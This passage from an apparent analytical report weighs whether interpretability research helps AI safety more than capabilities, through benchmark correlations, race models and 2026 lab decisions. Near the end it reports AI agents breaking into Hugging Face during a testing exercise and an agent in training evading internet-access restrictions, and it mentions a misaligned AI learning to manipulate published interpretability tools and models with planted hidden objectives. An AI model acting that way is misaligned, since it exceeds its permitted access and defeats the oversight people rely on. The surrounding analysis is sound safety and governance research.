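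The ledger also doesn't distinguish between developers, though it may matter a great deal whether the most careful or the least careful one gains the two months.

### The argument that both values rise together

In the spring of 2023, there were many interpretability findings but few known examples of models that had improved because of them. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* that this was less reassuring than it looked.

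Their premise was that people can improve a system more easily once they understand it, as medicine improved with knowledge of biology. They described three ways this could happen with neural networks. First, an attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case. Second, a finding might inspire capability researchers, as induction heads inspired H3. Third, a tool might help engineers iterate faster, for example by showing whether fine-tuning had taught the model a particular concept. This last effect would be the hardest for outsiders to see, since a company need not announce what made its engineers faster.

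The next premise is that safety requires the same kind of understanding. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, guessed that aligning models properly and detecting deception would require people to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in C, with no training. He expected anyone who understood models that well to be able to improve capabilities enormously. Engineers had found current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork, so he saw little reason to think they were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. This is why he described the research as "all one tech tree", comparing it to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs.

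The last premise is that the tools of 2023 provided very little understanding. Neel Nanda agreed, and thought interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment mostly because researchers were not yet good at it. If all this is right, the scarcity of capability gains shows only that the tools were weak. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that this could change once interpretability caught up with the most advanced models.

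The argument works well against anyone who infers that future tools will be harmless because past ones were. It does much less to settle whether interpretability does more good than harm. Suppose an amount of understanding *u* saves *au* months of safety work and *bu* months of capability work. Both savings grow with *u*, but the gap changes by (*b* − *a*)*u*, which can be positive or negative. Nanda accepted that the safety and capability values were "pretty correlated" and still judged interpretability far better on balance than most capability research.

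The capability gains might also arrive before the safety gains, as Nate Soares expected. In the ledger, suppose that five results each bring dangerous capability two months closer, but only the fifth completes the understanding that saves safety researchers 20 months. The gap grows from 12 months to 20 after four results, then falls to 2 after the fifth. Researchers who stopped after the fourth result would have made things worse, even though the whole programme would have been worth it.

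The ratio of *a* to *b* probably also varies between projects. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough on superposition could greatly improve people's ability to read language models, but could also lead to transformers that need a tenth of the computation. They thought a scheme for decoding features was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how transformers store them. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* suggests that studying an AI system's values is safer than studying its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it plan better.

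Such rules of thumb are plausible but hard to rely on. Hobbhahn and Chan put probes among the less risky techniques because probes seldom have major implications. Three years later, Goodfire used probes to train a model that solved more puzzles honestly, which is a gain in both safety and capability.

### The record since then

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote one of the earliest warnings about capability externalities, but he did not think the problem applied to transparency research, which includes interpretability. In an online exchange, he said that transparency research had shown almost no capability externalities, and asked for one example of a substantial advance in the state of the art that it had decisively influenced. Someone replied with Hyena, which developers have not widely adopted. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also says that H3 and similar work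 would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, but it cites H3 as evidence that understanding leads to capability gains.

Christopher Potts gives a very different account in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He thinks one could make "a very long list" of improvements that came from analysis. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method for explaining a network's decisions. Later researchers studied how transformers represent each word's position, saw the limits of the existing scheme and found others that helped make very long inputs possible. Potts also credits analysis with better vision transformers and steering.

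Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Potts includes any close study of how networks behave, even if it was informal and unrelated to safety. Hendrycks required a decisive influence on a leading model. Learned attention sinks probably come closest to meeting his standard, but they did not originate in safety research. His claim therefore still fits the publicly known effects of safety researchers' work, though it does not cover what companies have done privately with their own tools.

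Potts is much less positive about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or analysed activations to find the remedy. Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story. If he was right about both safety and capabilities, interpretability up to mid-2025 had widened the gap between them. Anthropic's later audits add to the safety gains, though it is hard to say how many months of progress they represent.

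Hendrycks's later writing makes his earlier claim less reassuring. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. If so, the field should also have produced no capability gains, as Bushnaq would predict of weak tools. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also doubts most of the proposed safety benefits, but holds that if interpretability did succeed for safety, it could certainly prove useful for capabilities.

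### The defender's advantage

Hobbhahn had made a more hopeful case in an earlier post, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*. He borrowed the idea from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to study it create a definite risk, while the vaccine they hope for may never work. Better ventilation, or a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, protects people without giving an attacker anything new. Hobbhahn thought many interpretability tools were more like ventilation.

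Hobbhahn gave several reasons. A developer who learns from a tool that a model is dangerous can switch it off immediately, whereas an engineer who learns something useful for capabilities still has to design an improvement. Researchers can also use most tools on weak models, or on a strong one during training, so they can make progress without building or releasing anything more dangerous. What they learn from one kind of network often applies to others. Hobbhahn also considered interpretability nearly necessary for alignment but optional for capabilities, because developers can improve test scores by trying many changes and keeping what works, but they can't rule out deception that way.

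The point about necessity seems the most convincing, because a tool saves an engineer only the time that trial and error would have taken. This point weakens as models grow and each trial costs more. The point about immediate benefits has held up less well, since Anthropic's product team could use the explanation of Claude's Russian answers as directly as its auditors could.

The comparison with biosecurity is also flawed because attackers and defenders in that field are usually different people, while an AI developer employs both the auditors and the engineers. Unless the company deliberately separates the two groups, each can use tools built for the other.

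Hobbhahn expected interpretability's advantage to disappear when people understood a system well enough to improve it but not why the improvement worked, and he gave scaling laws as an example. He also saw some chance that Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise late in training, would eventually help others make models learn faster. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least, because it used toy models far from the frontier. Another commenter raised a risk Hobbhahn had not considered, that a misaligned AI system could read about a published tool and learn to manipulate it.

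### Models that are easier to interpret

In an opinion that Hobbhahn and Chan published with their post, Stephen Casper questioned the assumption that understanding models better leads to more capable models. He noted that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, such as training a network to keep different concepts apart, dividing it into modules and forcing information through a bottleneck. He allowed for exceptions, including tools for editing models and some architectures.

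Casper's examples change the network, while probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis leave it unchanged, so an engineer can use a probe without losing performance. The trade-off may also be smaller than it once seemed. Hobbhahn and Chan cite SoLU, a change to language models that made their neurons somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. Nick Cammarata found that later improvements to an old image model made its neurons much easier to read.

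Where a safety gain requires giving up some capability, that loss is an alignment tax. If developers in a race won't accept it, the method won't save any months of safety work in practice.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with capabilities

Most of these arguments rely on intuition about how research will turn out. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) tried to replace it with measurement, by examining whether the benchmarks researchers use to track safety measure anything other than general capability.

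They began with a table *B* of results for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense, and put all the results on a common scale. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of results along which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model *i* is

capability score*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models.

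The team then calculated the correlation between these scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark. It used Spearman's correlation, which considers only the order of the models. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. Two of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

or 80%. Ren's team treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

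| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GCG | It resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28% |
| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's opinion back | −67% |
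| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. When a benchmark correlates negatively with capability, the problem it measures tends to get worse as models improve, so any progress must come from work aimed at that problem. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor way to predict how a benchmark would correlate with capability.

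A study of calibration shows that whether a score reflects calibration or accuracy can depend on what is being compared. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure, adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. It may measure calibration well when used to compare calibration methods on a single model. Across different language models, however, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

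### Why the correlation test does not fit interpretability

Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. Two years later, Barez and colleagues reported that interpretability still had no standard evaluation and that different methods used incompatible metrics. They also called the assumption that understanding models makes them safer "largely untested".

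Even a good safety benchmark would not be enough to weigh interpretability's safety gains against its capability gains. The correlation between safety and capability scores compares finished models, while interpretability is a set of methods that people apply to a model. Suppose a tool added five points to every model's safety score and five to every model's capability score. The order of the models would stay the same, and so would the correlation, although the tool had improved both scores. A high correlation could also arise because larger models do better on everything, whether or not anyone had studied their internals. When an interpretability finding inspires a new architecture, the gain appears in models that other people build later.

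*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes capability and safety improvements as only partially correlated. How well an agent uses its tools is largely separate from whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. Safety training reduced this kind of vulnerability much more than growth in general capability would have predicted. Someone who looked only at the correlation across models could have underestimated the effect of that training, which is a reason to test methods directly.

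### Comparing work with and without the tool

Hendrycks suggested a more suitable test in the exchange where he defended transparency research. Researchers apply a method, measure its effect on general capability and on a safety goal, such as detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model, and see which improves. For an interpretability tool, this means giving every group an identical copy of a model and the same data, computing power and working time.

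The experiment needs some teams to look for a planted fault, as in Anthropic's audits, and others to try to improve the model's performance. Within each group, randomly chosen teams would get the interpretability tool. The rest should get the best method that does not look inside the model, because Barez and colleagues note that other methods might do just as well. If the rest had no method at all, we would attribute gains to the tool that a simple search of the training data could have produced.

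Google DeepMind's team takes a pragmatic approach, which Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and tests its tools on tasks that stand in for safety goals. These tasks can show whether a tool helps safety, but finding out whether it helps capabilities more would require a matching set of engineering tasks.

Existing experiments provide only some of the evidence needed to compare safety gains with capability gains. Anthropic tested how well AI agents found a planted objective with and without its natural language autoencoder, but did not report testing the same agents on an engineering task. Goodfire's sycophancy experiment comes closer, since it measured general benchmarks as well as sycophancy. The penalty on reliance changed sycophancy much more than benchmark scores, so by that measure it helped safety more than capabilities. The experiment didn't test whether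 engineers could have used the same tool to raise benchmark scores.

If the researchers also train the model with the tool, they have to judge the model's safety some other way. Hobbhahn and Chan compared training against a safety tool to leaking a test set, and recommended keeping some safety evaluations in reserve. The experiment would also need about 90 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 3%, roughly those in Anthropic's audit, at the usual significance level. That is feasible with AI agents but very expensive with human teams.

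The results could then replace some of the guesses in the ledger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool cuts the time auditors need to find a fault by 40% and the time engineers need to trace one by 20%. If finding faults makes up a quarter of the remaining safety work, the tool saves 10% of 60 months, or 6 months. If tracing faults makes up a tenth of the capability work, it saves 2% of 48 months, or about 1 month. The gap between the two falls from 12 months to about 7. If the shares were reversed, the tool would save 2.4 months of each, and the gap would stay at 12 months. An experiment could measure the 40% and the 20%, but labs would still have to use their judgement to estimate the shares.

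Research on induction heads influenced the design of H3, and an experiment lasting a few weeks could not detect an effect like that. To find such effects, someone has to ask the designers what led them to an idea and what they would have tried otherwise. Hobbhahn and Chan did part of this in 2023, when they confirmed with the researchers who wrote two capability papers that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation.

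## How an advantage from interpretability changes a race

The ledger in months grouped all AI developers together, but in a race it matters which developer a finding helps. Political scientists and economists have built simple models of such races. Interpretability could change some of the quantities in these models, including one developer's lead over the next and the size of the alignment tax, although the models are not about interpretability.

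### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner gets to switch on its system.

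A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only if it sets its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning in this way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays if

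*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and disaster follows 80% of the time. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. Two teams with equal capabilities take no precautions.

In this model, an interpretability finding that makes one team more capable can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which team gains. If the leader in the first example privately gains 0.1, its lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70%. If the second team gains 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

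Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors let each team draw its capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and it usually wins only if the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the race is close, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

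More competitors also tend to add risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), so going from two teams to five can reduce each team's safety level by 60%.

### Races that luck can decide

A tiny advantage in score settles Armstrong's race for certain. Research is rarely so predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to allow for luck. If *q* is a side's score after subtracting its safety, side 1 wins with probability

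exp(*mq*₁) / (exp(*mq*₁) + exp(*mq*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is decided by a coin toss. A score advantage of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10 and over 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making capabilities public increases the risk only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing distant rivals that they needn't compete outweighs the harm of showing close rivals how close they are.

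Interpretability could make a race more decisive. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low while people are still searching for an approach that works, and high once people know how effort turns into results. Engineers who understood why a training method worked would waste fewer attempts, so the best-funded lab could rely more on its resources and less on luck.

The researchers also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI companies better, since the second-best lab also trains and releases powerful models. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each side may choose only half as much safety as before. Its own precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now only partly protect it against a disaster.

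### Two labs and two kinds of gain

A small example with invented numbers shows why it matters what kind of gain interpretability produces. Two labs each choose a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. Lab 1 wins with probability

P₁ = 1/2 + (*B*₁ − *ks*₁) − (*B*₂ − *ks*₂)

where *B* is a lab's underlying strength and *k* is the performance it gives up for each unit of care. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A lab gains 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise, so lab 1's expected gain is *s*₁P₁.

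A little more care makes a win more likely to be safe, which is worth P₁ per unit of care. It also makes a win less likely, which costs *ks*₁ per unit. The lab does best where these are equal:

P₁ = *ks*₁

If the labs are equally strong, each wins half the time, so *ks* = 1/2 and *s* = 1/(2*k*). At *k* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5. Suppose interpretability makes care less of a burden for both labs, perhaps because an audit that used to hold up a release for months now takes weeks. If *k* falls to 0.8, both choose *s* = 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

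Suppose instead that *k* stays at 1 and interpretability gives lab 1 a private lead of 0.15 in strength. The two conditions become

2*s*₁ = 0.65 + *s*₂
2*s*₂ = 0.35 + *s*₁

The solution is *s*₁ = 0.55 and *s*₂ = 0.45. Because *k* is 1, these are also the labs' chances of winning. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, hardly better than with no lead. Lab 1 can take more care, but lab 2 takes less to keep up and still wins 45% of the time.

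| What interpretability changes | Care chosen by labs 1 and 2 | Chance of a safe outcome | Change in final score of labs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | none |
| Care costs 20% less for both | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.625 | none |
| Care costs 20% less for lab 1 only | 0.625 and 0.50 | 0.563 | none |
| Lab 1 gains 0.15 in strength | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.505 | +0.10 and +0.05 |
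| Both labs gain 0.15 in strength | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | +0.15 and +0.15 |

With a lead of *D*, the chance of a safe outcome is 1/2 + 2*D*²/9, so doubling the lead quadruples the gain in safety. A lead of 0.6 gives a chance of 0.58, and a lead of 1.5 makes safety certain. The formula suggests that a lead has to be very large to improve safety much.

The example assumes that luck plays a large part. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, where luck plays none, the same lead of 0.15 would raise the leader's safety from 0 to 0.15. The example also assumes maximum enmity, which means that a lab gets nothing if its rival wins safely. With an enmity of *e*, equal labs choose a care level of 1/(2*ek), so reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 would help exactly as much as reducing what labs give up for the same care by 20%. Finally, the example assumes that both labs understand the risk. A lab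 that thought its models were already safe would see no reason to take more care, however little it had to give up.

### When labs compete away a safety gain

In the example, the labs took more care when being careful became easier. They might instead have taken more risk, as cyclists may ride faster when they wear helmets. Researchers call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and co-authors in which risk compensation can entirely cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough. If companies kept building the same systems, the breakthrough would make those systems safer. But it also lets them build more capable and riskier systems with the same overall danger as before, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

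A small change to the two-lab example has the same effect. Suppose an interpretability tool catches some dangerous faults whatever the labs do, and so adds 0.2 to each lab's safety at no cost. A win is now safe with probability *s* + 0.2, and the best choice satisfies

P = *k*(*s* + 0.2)

With equal labs and *k* = 1, a tool that adds 0.2 to safety lowers each lab's care to 0.3. Total safety is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before the tool existed, because both labs have used the whole gain to go faster. If the tool adds 0.5, the labs stop taking any care of their own and total safety is still 0.5. A tool that adds more than 0.5 does raise total safety, because the labs have no care left to cut. For example, a tool that adds 0.7 raises it to 0.7.

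At *k* = 0.8, labs give up less for each additional unit of care, so they take more care. Free protection doesn't change that trade-off for labs that were already as careful as they were willing to be. A tool that shortens audits is more like the *k* = 0.8 version. Goodfire's probe penalty against cheating may be more like free protection, since it didn't reduce performance on the puzzles.

Trager's model similarly has a limit beyond which companies cannot practically gain more performance. A company at that limit cannot turn extra safety into speed, so safety improvements always reduce its risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small improvements may do the most good at companies that care little about safety, and may encourage recklessness at those that care somewhat. A safety improvement can increase the total risk, but only under assumptions that the group thinks are highly unlikely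 to hold in practice.

The group also notes that the model leaves out safety research that helps companies reach higher performance. Interpretability is research of that kind. With such research, the group expects some risk compensation even from companies that were at the limit, though probably less than from companies far below it.

Risk can also rise when developers choose between a few distinct systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab sells a model with a 5% risk of disaster and holds back a stronger one with a 20% risk. A new tool cuts the stronger model's risk to 12%, and the lab decides this is low enough to release it. The tool has made the stronger model safer but raised the risk people face from 5% to 12%. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found such reversals in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can use a risky technology now or wait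 until they understand it better. The reversals arise when competitors have not yet deployed the riskiest versions.

Whether a lab compensates also depends on who decides first. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a lab that sets its capabilities and its own level of safety work before outsiders add safety work of their own. The outside work then always makes survival more likely, because the lab can no longer respond to it. Similarly, a lab would preserve the whole benefit of an interpretability tool if it set its release rule before the tool existed and kept the rule afterwards, but in practice the lab learns about the tool and can revise the rule.

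Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research leads a rushed but reasonable developer to spend more on safety. Lab 1 behaved this way when it gained its lead, using a third of the extra 0.15 for care and keeping the rest as speed. But the argument is about one developer's choices, and in the two-lab example the rival's response cancelled most of the benefit.

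### What happens to arrival dates

None of these race models includes time, but the final scores in the table give a rough idea of speed. When the same level of care requires a smaller sacrifice in performance, each lab still gives up 0.5 in performance but is more careful, so dangerous capability arrives no sooner. When one lab gains a private lead, both labs' scores rise, lab 1's because it is stronger and lab 2's because it has cut its care. When both labs gain in strength, both reach dangerous capability sooner and neither is more careful, which is the worst result in the table for anyone who needs time to prepare.

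*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a formula for how many months such gains save. The paper assumes that racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By its formula, a finding that makes capability research 10% more productive throughout that period shortens it to about 17 months.

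A lab could also use that finding to do more safety research. Under the same formula, it could cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to about 41%, move the freed 9 percentage points to safety research, and still finish in 18 months. This is the simplest form of the hopeful case for dual-use interpretability, but it requires a lab to choose safety over a one-month advantage, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that a racing lab would. In its model, competition for the commercial prize is the main reason labs race as fast as they do, and a rule that set the same research share for every lab would lengthen the 18 months to 69.

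In the model, extra safety work does not replace a common rule on research shares. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6% if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but could still race, and to 4.1% under the common rule. The difference shows how much the model's safety depends on time. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

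### Whether people who are ahead slow down

The models assume that labs calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a similar situation by pairing them in a game about AI development. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

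The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. These players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and after an opponent had chosen it.

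A lead made players more careful if both had just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, so those taking risks did not seem to stop once they were ahead. Winners also tended to make more unsafe choices than losers.

Games between strangers for small stakes are weak evidence about how companies behave. The players also risked only a setback to themselves, whereas a disaster at a lab could harm everybody. But the results are consistent with the two-lab example, in which a lead for one side puts pressure on the other. They also cast some doubt on the assumption that a leader will use its lead to be careful.

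### Spending a lead on safety

In 2025 Amodei made the best-known version of the argument that a lead provides time, though he applied it more to countries than to companies. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that export controls on chips could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of that time to make interpretability more reliable before building truly powerful AI.

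If the powerful systems arrived in 2027 and the allies used a full two-year lead, it would run out in 2029, one year before the earliest date in his range for interpretability. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If it meets that goal, the lead would be long enough.

Amodei was less hopeful about companies. In a footnote, he doubted that even those within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, given the economic value of AI. He thought they might just manage it if truly compelling evidence of danger appeared, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The actions of AI companies in 2026 test both the argument and the doubt.

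Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

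This change fits the models closely. In Armstrong's race, a team with no lead cannot take precautions without falling behind, and Anthropic stopped promising to take a precaution even when it had no lead. The change also makes the argument for leads easier to test, because a company that will pause only when it is well ahead has in effect said that it would use a large lead for safety. But the company judges how large its lead is, and in a close race the condition may never be met. A release rule also offers limited protection against risk compensation, because a company can revise the rule under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did.

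OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that date, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In late September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

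These pauses show that a lab in a close race can stop, at least for a while, which counts against the bleakest reading of the models. They provide less evidence about how a lead affects the decision to pause. OpenAI paused because its own agents had attacked another company and then escaped further controls, and continuing would have exposed it to more such incidents, not because it was far enough ahead to stop. This is closer to Amodei's exception for compelling evidence, although the evidence came from the agents' behavior rather than from a study of their internals.

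In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He named interpretability as one use for that time. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

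Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Outside evaluators could check how a company uses its time, but they do not by themselves slow it down. The step that would slow progress depends on rivals agreeing to it, and Amodei thinks some forms of agreement would need government support because of legal obstacles. If a lab could slow down just by using up its own lead, it would not need its rivals' consent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports his focus on agreement. In its model, when one lab adopts the slower common pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

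In his second essay on pacing, from November, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic gave up some of its lead, because they would have to know how far ahead it would otherwise have been.

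Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. Amodei, for example, asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In the two-lab example, this lowers *k*, because a careful lab loses less ground if its care also helps it hire. Mowshowitz calls the effect good in general, but he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He argues that it could set an example just as well from second place.

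The record of 2026 therefore gives little support to the idea that labs build a lead and then use it to make time for safety work. One lab made its promise to pause conditional on having a lead, another paused after its agents caused harm, and both say they want their competitors to slow down with them. An interpretability finding that puts one lab a few months ahead could still give it time for safety work, but nobody has yet shown a lab using a lead that way.

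Even a lab that did so might not gain enough time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He does not think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right, no lead that companies or countries could realistically get from interpretability would give them enough time.

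### Interpretability as a national asset

Governments have their own reasons to want better interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes it as a "front-line defense" against weaknesses that hostile states and other groups might exploit in today's most advanced AI systems. The memo also says that understanding AI systems could lead to breakthroughs in designing them. It treats this capability gain, which worried safety researchers in 2023, as a benefit to the country and a reason to fund the research.

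The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists interpretability among the research areas that federal agencies should support. It connects interpretability to defence, where commanders cannot safely rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. In a race between states, predictability may matter more than a higher test score. An army that understood its AI well enough to trust it could deploy it earlier than a rival with an equally capable model.

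In the race models, earlier use is also a source of danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. If the rivals are very hostile and the gap is small enough, the trailing rival is willing to take the risk of using it while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A modest lead from interpretability, whether American or Chinese, could therefore make the other country less cautious.

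A mistaken belief about who is ahead can have the same effect as a real lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A country that boasts of understanding its AI systems better than anyone else might provoke a similar response, since its rivals would find the claim hard to check.

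Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's call to slow down. Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This criticism had some basis, because Amodei pairs his plan with restrictions on chips for China and insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. The White House Accord that six American technology companies signed in September covers safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

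The reaction in China suggests that widening a lead can also raise enmity, which Amodei's argument about leads leaves out. In Armstrong's model the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead makes the leader safer only if enmity grows proportionally less. If export controls widened a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. Interpretability that let both countries be careful with less loss of speed would avoid this problem, but a government that funds the research to stay ahead has less reason to let its rival use the results.

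## Publishing, withholding or sharing interpretability results

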